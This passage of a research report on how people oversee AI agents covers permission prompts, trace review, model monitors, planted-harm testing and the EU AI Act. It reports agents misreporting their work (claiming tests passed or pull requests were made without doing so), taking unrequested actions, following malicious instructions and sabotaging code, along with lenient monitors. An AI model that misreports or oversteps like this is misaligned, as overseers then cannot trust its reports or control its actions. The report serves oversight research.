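| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six errands | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few of the flawed currency plans but made some of the correct alarm plans wrong. For the trip errand, the plan was fine but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so only people who could review its actions could fix the mistake. Across all six errands, the differences in results were too small to be reliable. Being involved in both the planning and action stages also increased people's mental load.

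The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and today's agents write better plans. Editing may therefore help less now, since more of the plans that users change would already have been correct. The researchers also chose the errands, and each had one correct outcome, so participants had no personal preferences to add. By contrast, the people who tried Magentic-UI usually edited plans to include such preferences. Plan editing seems better suited to telling an agent what the user wants than to finding its errors.

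A user can also check the work at points along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 48 people, confirming at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

A simple calculation shows how far apart such checks should be. Suppose a check takes *k* minutes, each step takes *s* minutes, and each step has a small chance *p* of going wrong. A mistake spoils the steps between it and the next check, which is half of them on average. Checking every *m* steps then adds about this many minutes per step:

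*k*/*m* + *psm*/2

The term *k*/*m* is time spent checking, and *psm*/2 is time spent redoing work. The total is lowest when *m* = √(2*k*/*ps*). With half-minute checks, quarter-minute steps and a 2% chance of error, the best interval is about 14 steps, or roughly three checks in a run of 40. This assumes that the user notices the mistake and the agent can redo the work. If an action can't be undone, the user has to check it before the agent takes it.

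### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Watching an agent work could in principle catch the errors that a plan doesn't reveal. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 tasks, each on a website they built with one dark pattern, a design that steers visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings, which they could pause or skip.

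On ten of the tasks, people avoided the trick more often when supervising the agent. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. The paper reports 14 improvements, which matches its results only if the four ties count as improvements.

But the agent may deserve much of the credit. When Operator worked without a supervisor, it avoided the trick on 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Those were the five on which supervised participants did worst:

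| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On the other 11 tasks, supervised participants avoided the trick at least 90% of the time. People therefore did much worse on tasks where the agent needed their judgment than on tasks it could handle alone.

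Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted its choice of trash bags, then revisited the website and realized the bags might be too small. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Eight described switching between its written plan and the browser, which often made them miss actions.

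Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough. Watching a recording is also different from controlling a live agent. But the narrowed attention is a plausible problem for any interface that shows the agent's chosen path without the alternatives.

### Which decisions should reach the user

An agent should ask the user about a decision if a mistake would be hard to undo or if the answer depends on something only the user knows. Few actions are likely to meet the first condition. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer platform. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would prompt the user about 16 times over 50 runs of 40 actions each, rather than 2,000 times. Anthropic used a model to make this estimate.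 About half of the actions were software work, so an agent that runs errands would probably need to ask more often.

The second condition covers choices as well as risks. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This gives users something to decide, whereas they are likely to just click "Yes" when asked to approve an unfamiliar command.

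For the museum errand, the software could divide the decisions like this:

| Moment in the run | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| Opening pages and comparing prices | Continue without asking |
| Adding a ticket to the cart | Continue, because the user can remove it |
| Finding that Saturday is sold out | Ask, and show the other days side by side |
| Sending an address to a new recipient | Ask, unless a saved permission covers it |
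| Paying | Ask, and show the museum, date, total and refund terms |

The payment prompt should repeat the user's original request next to the details of the purchase. If it showed "You asked for Saturday" beside "Ticket for Tuesday", the user could see the mismatch without searching through the agent's steps. None of these experiments tested such a prompt, but it would address the problem that people approve actions they can't easily compare with what they wanted.

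Agents shouldn't ask for approval of actions that the user can easily undo. They also shouldn't ask the user to confirm a change the user has just requested, which three of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found excessive. Software can make more prompts unnecessary by making more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and deletion to a recycle bin. An agent can draft an email without permission and ask only before sending it.

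Some of the commands that most users can't interpret are dangerous, so removing the prompts for them makes sense only if something else limits the damage, such as an automated reviewer or an isolated environment with no access to valuable files. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands, so this review needs someone who has set aside time for it and can see what each command will change, rather than someone answering a prompt in the middle of other work.

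## Reviewing what an agent did

Users approve or watch only a small part of most runs, so much of the checking happens after the agent has finished. They can review the result, the agent's closing summary and the trace. In several small experiments, better displays of the trace made review faster. None showed that people caught clearly more of the agent's mistakes, and in two, people became more confident in their judgments.

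### Too much in the trace, too little in the summary

A full trace like Magentic-UI's probably contains most of what a reviewer needs, but the useful parts are hard to find. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labeled every step of 96 runs by web agents. An average run had about 12 steps, only three of which held evidence for the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, dead ends and failed clicks.

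Source links are shorter but lose context. If an agent filtered apartments by price and location, its link may open the page without those filters, so the user has to repeat the search to see the agent's results.

The shortest record of what an agent did is its closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logged actions in thousands of real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about 9% of the session's actions.

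That figure overstates how much the messages leave out, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims could therefore cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. A sentence such as "I updated all the tests" would count as one action even if it described 20 edits.

Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, it reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge new code, but its log contained no such action.

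Agents also dropped about 28% of their planned steps on average, and the further a run departed from the original plan, the more the closing message resembled the plan instead of the actual work. The comparison was crude because it used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing. Still, developers who read only the plan and the result may miss these departures, since the closing message may match the plan even when the work didn't.

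### Mistakes people missed in the full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They could inspect the trace, change the plan and try again.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to a shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
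| Compare a family's annual aquarium passes with day tickets | 10 of 12 |

On the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price six times and used an estimate instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices, and only two participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were two.

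Each of these mistakes was a small slip within a sensible plan. Some participants also had doubts but dismissed them. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the official website and decided to trust it anyway. The table counts the final results of person and agent together, so it doesn't separate mistakes that people overlooked from those they saw but couldn't fix.

### Three shorter versions

The second study tested three ways to summarize a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's actions as connected boxes. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. A "specification" listed what the task required and which assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was right, and they could still open the full trace.

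| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right website, search it in the right order and still read the wrong price, and a flowchart shows only the steps that went well. The specification focused people on whether the answer met each condition. It also took longer, and people went back to the full trace more often because they felt disconnected from how the agent had worked.

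The ranking is uncertain because each summary came with its own tasks. The specification may have done best partly because its mistakes were easier to spot.

### Faster review without more mistakes caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement with a green check if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item opened the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

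The researchers reported effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new interface. The typical spread was about 62 seconds, so *g* is −0.65 after the correction, a medium effect that is negative because people took less time.

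| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught a mistake | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Time for all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when people missed a mistake (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The gain in accuracy comes to two judgments out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from two right answers that they had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

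With 12 participants, the effects on time and confidence are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved when catching a mistake runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. The interval for confidence after a missed mistake runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green check mark. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. However, many redid the task in their own browser, which could have hidden a benefit for people who check less thoroughly in everyday use.

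Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. The tool they tested, HANSEL, picks out the few web pages an answer depends on and reopens them with the agent's filters still applied and the relevant text highlighted. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong, and had to submit the right answer themselves. When they got it right, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with a standard display of the answer, source links and trace.

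Participants submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Chance could easily explain differences this small. Average confidence rose from 4.8 out of 7 without HANSEL to 6.1 with it. Some people used the pages to check the answer independently, while others confirmed only that the agent had taken the steps they expected.

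One display did improve accuracy, but on a different kind of task. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions about traces, such as how an agent had divided its time. With the new display, people answered 38% faster and got 93% right instead of 80%. They knew from the questions what to look for and where to find it, whereas a reviewer who doesn't know whether anything went wrong has no such question to start from.

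### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how people review code written by an agent, which can pass its tests and still contain a mistake. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent error that the provided checks missed in two, and had an error that made the checks fail in the other two. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

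Participants fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where the error remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when the error remained as when they had fixed it.

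In one task, the program had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero and the program would return $50. Rerunning the provided example or testing a canceled charge wouldn't expose it.

Few people failed because they didn't check at all. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

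| What participants did | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required one | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the error | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the error | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it (including two fixed another way) | 28% | 51% |

In five cases, participants misread evidence that was on their screen. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but they did better because they targeted their checks more precisely and interpreted the results correctly more often. Practice may explain part of this. At least one participant also took the feedback as a hint that the tasks contained traps, and users rarely get such a hint in ordinary work.

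Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the error, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of review would have caught it. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had caught the error than their confidence was. Thoroughness averaged 4.1 out of 5 when they caught it and 3.5 when they missed it.

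Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, the pattern makes sense, because designing the refund test requires understanding the program, and people don't necessarily gain that understanding by delegating. Agents also let less skilled people produce code that they can't evaluate.

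The rates also depended heavily on the error. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 fixed a scheduling error that merged back-to-back classes. The overall rate of 39% therefore applies only to these six errors and isn't a general estimate of how much people miss.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent error came immediately after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks differed between the two sets of cases, so this is only weak evidence that a single success restores trust. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent errors whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

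### A second model that points out decisions

Many participants checked the code without knowing what to look for. A second model could read the whole record and point out consequential decisions they should verify, citing evidence for each. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) call such a model a monitor. They tested monitors on AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three sets of 100 software examples.

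| Set | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Important rules in the code that the task description leaves out |
| SilentSwap | Five changes that contradict the description but pass the existing tests |
| FeedbackTrace | A decision to which a real user later objected, using only the record before the objection |

They also built software that sorts the record before the monitor reads it. It groups what the user requested, what the agent did and what the agent reported, and links each item to the original text. The sorting uses no language model.

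Sorting improved most results, but the monitors still missed a lot. On FeedbackTrace, eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of examples with the raw record and 37–61% with the sorted one. When Sun and colleagues traced three models' failures in more detail, they found that the relevant evidence was in the model's input in every failure on FeedbackTrace and in roughly 70–80% of failures on the other two sets. Like the programmers who misread their own test results, the models often had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant.

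A monitor also has to stay quiet when nothing needs attention. The same three models judged 50 real coding sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. With the sorted record, they did as follows:

| Model | Sessions correctly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

Suppose one run in ten contains a decision the user should check. Out of 1,000 runs, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 54 and raise 144 false alarms, so about one alert in four would be justified. GPT-5.6 Luna would flag 850 runs, which is little better than asking the user to review everything. Users could easily start dismissing such alerts, as many do with permission prompts. Newer models may do better.

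Sun and colleagues also added a review step to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on known failures. In one, Codex reported that a check of a live online service had passed, but the software had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. With the review step, Codex reported that the connection remained untested. Without the review step, Codex didn't report the central problem in four of the five tasks, and in the fifth it mentioned the problem only after acting. The researchers ran each task only once with the review step and once without, so the results can't show how often it works. They also didn't test whether users make better decisions with a monitor's help.

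### Who checks the monitor

A monitor can make the same mistakes as the agent, or accept the agent's account too readily. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether an agent's log supported the claims in its closing message, then checked 99 of those judgments by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, compared with 36% in the human check. It accepted 37 claims that the human check rejected, and rejected only seven that the human check accepted.

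Simple matching rules couldn't settle these claims, so the rejection rate isn't typical of everything agents report. The judge was also a small 2025 model from the same developer as most of the agents, and models can favor text written by models in their own family. But the direction of the error still matters, because a lenient monitor would approve the unsupported claims it is supposed to catch.

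Some of AgentMonBench's scores also come from models. Two model judges agreed in 40 of 48 comparisons on whether sorting the record helped. But on one measure of how well GLM-5.3 located changes in the code, one judge gave it 0.65 out of 1 and the other gave it 0.38 for the same answers. If a third model were added to settle such disagreements, its reliability would be in question too.

Ordinary software can do some checks without a model's judgment. If an agent reports that all tests pass, the software can search the log for a test run after the last edit and mark the claim as unverified if it finds none. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend marking claims about results this way when no action in the log verifies them.

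For claims that require judgment, every alert should link to the original evidence so that the user can quickly dismiss a false alarm. Decisions that the monitor misses produce no alert, so the only way to find them is to review some of the runs it didn't flag.

A small sample gives limited reassurance. If someone reviews 20 randomly chosen unflagged runs and finds no mistakes, the true mistake rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit with 95% confidence), even if the reviewer never misses a mistake. If the reviewer catches 13 in 24 mistakes, like the participants in the third Magentic-UI study, the upper limit rises to about 26%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 60 runs with a perfect reviewer and about 110 with one who catches 13 in 24. A company could spread that work across a team, but it is too much for most individual users.

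### What to put in the record

The mistakes on the aquarium task suggest that a short record should include what the agent assumed and what it failed to find. The agent guessed a price it couldn't find and assumed that the family didn't live in the state. A list of steps can easily hide both mistakes, because it leaves out assumptions and shows a failed search as just another page visit. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies valued the list of assumptions, and several wanted to know what the agent had looked for without finding.

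For the aquarium task, the record could look like this:

| Item | Status | What the user can open |
|---|---|---|
| Youth ticket price | Not found, so the agent used an estimate | The pages it searched |
| Residency | Assumed to be out of state | The ticket page with the residency option |
| Days of the visits | Assumed to cost the same, although prices vary by day | The price calendar |
| Adult ticket price | Found | The ticket page |
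| Four visits in a year | Included | The calculation |

The user would see the main problems in the first three rows, without reading the trace. For code, the equivalent is a list of requirements that no test covers, which Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting. In the billing task, this list would have shown participants that refunds were untested.

There is no good evidence yet that such a record helps people catch more mistakes. The interface in the third Magentic-UI study already listed requirements and assumptions, and people caught the same number of mistakes as before. Putting unresolved items first, as in the table, might help, and so might reserving check marks for items confirmed by something other than the agent's own account, such as a test result. Neither change has been tested.

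An empty list of assumptions may be incomplete, because an agent can't list an assumption that it didn't recognize as one. Two participants suspected that a very short list meant something was missing. An empty list of sources can also be a warning. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that answered a question about the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum from its own "domain knowledge". HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, so the user could see that the agent hadn't looked it up.

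Users also need a way to change the record, because they don't always know what they want at the start. Some participants adjusted their goals after seeing partial results, and one decided that five of the six tuna recipes were enough. Several wanted to correct a requirement or assumption and have the agent redo only the affected work. On the aquarium task, a user could change "out of state" to "resident" and get a new comparison without starting again. If the agent will also buy the passes, the software should show the record before the payment, while a correction still costs nothing.

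## Testing whether users are in control

The best way to test whether users can control an agent is to plant harmless copies of serious mistakes in realistic runs and count how many users stop them in time. The test also needs legitimate requests, to measure how often users refuse actions they should have allowed.

### Choosing and planting the harms

The tester first lists the harms that would matter most to the product's users. For a shopping agent, these might be buying a ticket for the wrong day and sending an address to a stranger. For an agent that handles files, the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* are a good source of realistic cases.

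Some planted harms should be visible in the request itself, such as a payment to the wrong company. Others should depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the prohibited rows.

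The test should also include permitted actions that nobody requested. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they wanted without crossing any permission boundary.

Each harm needs to be tested in several versions, because how often users catch a mistake can depend heavily on which mistake it is. The pilot for the silent-error experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues didn't show how much harder some errors were to catch than others.

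Researchers can keep the test harmless by using a mock shop, a fake card number or a copy of the user's files. Participants should know they are in a study, but should not learn which behavior it measures until it ends.

### Noticing, acting and acting in time

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) links successful error detection to how easy the errors are to detect, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. To find out which of these failed, the tester should record when evidence of the error appears on the screen, when the user notices it, when they act, and the last moment when acting would still prevent the harm.

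Suppose the wrong ticket date appears in the agent's log after three minutes, and the payment prompt appears after six. A user who notices the date at minute four and refuses the payment has succeeded, while one who approves the payment and notices at minute eight is too late. If a user clicks "Stop" at minute five but a subagent completes the purchase anyway, the software has failed, because the user acted in time.

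A refusal should count as a success only if the agent doesn't then cause the same harm another way.

### Comparing users with no review and with software

Agents don't carry out every planted harm, even when nobody is watching. Hossain and colleagues gave a small open model tasks containing malicious instructions, with software that approved its requests. The agent completed the harmful action in 52 of 120 runs. If a test had counted every run without harm as a harm the user had caught, someone who approved everything would have scored 57%.

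*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in tests of how well people work with AI. It recommends measuring how often the best low-effort strategy, such as submitting the AI's own answer, succeeds, and measuring it again whenever the model changes. In a test of oversight, the equivalent strategy is to approve everything.

The tester should also run an automated check against the same harms, with no person involved. Hossain and colleagues' monitor traces where the data in each file came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. It reduced completed harms from 52 to 6, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

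Adding a person to an automated check can let more needless actions through. In Yan's experiment, a model referred all seven needless actions to the user, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required. Users then approved 46% of the needless actions. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all seven needless actions, but also the three required ones. Which approach is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

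This comparison is unfair if the developer has already tuned the automated check on the same harms. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, retest its automated reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Other testers should hide some of their planted harms from the developer.

### False alarms and confidence

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two systems can lead to equally accurate decisions but different kinds of error. It uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to answer yes or no. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that users refuse and *F* is the share of harmless requests they refuse, their sensitivity is:

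*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who refuses at random has a *d′* of 0, because *H* and *F* are equal.

Hossain and colleagues' user study provides the figures needed for this calculation. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated the combined effect of those steps in one place.

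| Interface | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 s |
| Instructions and log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| Combined effect | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 s |

People told harmful and harmless requests apart better with the more informative interfaces, but they also refused more requests of both kinds, so some of the increase in harmful requests refused came from greater caution. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth interface than with the third, but this difference could be due to chance (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher).

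Hossain and colleagues caution that real users won't face an even split of harmful and harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a user with the refusal rates in the last row would turn down about 140 harmless requests and have a three-in-four chance of stopping the harmful one. Real users would probably become less suspicious and refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

Testers should also ask people how sure they are of each decision. These answers can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong). Someone who is 90% sure of a judgment scores 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the score improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the combined effect.

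An average can hide false confidence, so the tester should also report confidence separately for missed harms, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did.

### Long sessions and several runs at once

A short test can make users look more careful than they are. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, but Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. Testers should randomly assign some people to see the planted harm early and others after 50 or more prompts.

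Randomizing the timing would show whether the length of the session causes any decline. A study would need about 100 people at each position to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%.

Many users also supervise more than one agent. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. The developers typically ran three sessions, and sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or needed input. A realistic test would therefore compare supervising one run with supervising three, and plant some harms in a run the user isn't viewing.

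Users who work faster don't necessarily have more control. In a second study, 16 developers used a tool that combined planning, logging and a dashboard. They completed coding tasks at a 63% higher rate, but didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them.

Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by their coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. A test of alerts should therefore record what users do after seeing one.

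### How many people to test

If *n* people each face one planted harm and a share *p* of them catch it, the approximate 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In Anthropic's test, 143 of 1,053 people caught the dangerous command, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%. If a smaller test found that 12 of 30 people caught a harm, the interval would be roughly 22% to 58%. A company with that result wouldn't know whether its users catch a quarter of such harms or more than half.

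Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people. With the same 40% catch rate, 120 people would narrow it to 31–49%. Comparing two interfaces takes even more people. A study needs about 385 for each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 40% to 50%.

A small test can reveal a serious problem. If none of 30 people catch a harm, probably fewer than 10% of users would.

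Planting several harms for one person gives less information than planting each for a different person, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Suppose 20 people each face six harms and the correlation between any one person's decisions is 0.2. Their 120 decisions give only about as much information as 120 / (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2) = 60 decisions from different people. Participants who notice one planted harm may also start looking for others.

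### When a prompt earns its cost

Once we have measured the catch rate, we can estimate whether a permission prompt is worth the interruption. If an action has a probability *q* of causing a loss *L*, and the user catches a share *h* of harmful actions, the prompt prevents an average loss of *qLh*. We can compare that with the value of the time the prompt takes from the user.

Suppose each action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5,000 of harm. The user takes 20 seconds to answer each prompt, and their time is worth $60 an hour, so each prompt costs 33 cents. The catch rates come from Anthropic's test, but the harm and wage figures are made up.

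| Catch rate | Average saving per prompt | Saving minus time |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | $0.85 | $0.52 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $0.68 | $0.35 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $0.25 | −$0.08 |

The same prompt is worth having early in a session but not late. It breaks even at a catch rate of 6.7%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it is worthwhile only for actions with an expected loss (*qL*) above $2.45, and at 5%, only for those with an expected loss above $6.67.

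If users also refuse 3% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes two minutes, these refusals add 6 cents to the cost per prompt.

A prompt is worth much less if an automated reviewer has already checked the action. Anthropic's testers added only six catches out of 1,053. At that rate, a prompt after the review would save about 3 cents but take 33 cents' worth of the user's time.

A slower prompt can be better value if it helps people catch more. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the combined-effect interface took 17 seconds longer than the short description and led to more needless refusals, which together would cost about 40 cents more per prompt. Its higher catch rate would save an extra $1.54, so it would be worthwhile even if the real improvement were only a third as large.

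In these averages, a rare $5,000 loss counts the same as many small losses with the same total. Someone who couldn't afford to lose $5,000 might reasonably accept more interruptions than the averages justify.

### Testing what users know about cost and disclosure

The test should also check whether users learn anything from the meters. After a run, but before opening the log, users should estimate what the run cost, how long it took and who received their data. The tester then compares their answers with the log.

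An estimate of 50 cents for the $2.17 example run would be too low by a factor of more than four. In the medical appointment example, someone who named only the clinic and their colleagues would have missed two of the four recipients, the model provider and the reminder service. The tester should also count recipients that the user names but that aren't in the log. Carbon has no exact answer to compare with, so it is better to ask whether the user knows that the figure is a rough estimate.

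Asking people whether they understood the meter isn't enough. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) tested different amounts of friction in reading a privacy policy, including a comprehension quiz, in a randomized experiment. Self-reported understanding was high in every group, at 85.4% overall, so it did little to distinguish the groups.

A control group that does the same task without the meter would show how much people learn from the meter beyond what they would have guessed. To test whether users act on the information, the tester can include a run in which the agent keeps opening the same files, and record how much it spends before the user stops it.

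The log also needs checking, or users may score well by repeating its mistakes. Testers can compare the log's cost figures with the provider's invoice. To check disclosures, they can give the agent a unique fake phone number and see whether the log lists every test website that receives it.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's legal requirement for human oversight. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

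The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for, not on whether it is an agent. Examples in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) include analyzing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore fall under Article 14, while one that only buys museum tickets probably wouldn't.

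Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

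The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The test measures in the second column are suggestions, not part of the law.

| What Article 14 requires people to be able to do | What a test could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect problems | Share of planted harms that users notice |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Approval of wrong recommendations, and confidence in those approvals |
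| Interpret the output correctly | Answers to questions about what the agent did |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Share of noticed harms that users correct |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Time until everything stops, and what remains unfinished |

An approval button covers only part of this list. It lets a person refuse an action, but Anthropic's test showed that it doesn't ensure they recognize when to refuse. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to the user doesn't establish meaningful human responsibility.

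A warning about automation bias has the same weakness. A training slide might make people aware of the bias without helping them catch more mistakes, so a company would need to compare the share of mistakes people catch with and without the training.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a test score can't show whether a system complies. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize such oversight rules for assuming oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. A planted-harm test would at least give a regulator evidence of whether the people assigned to oversee a system can prevent the harms it might cause.
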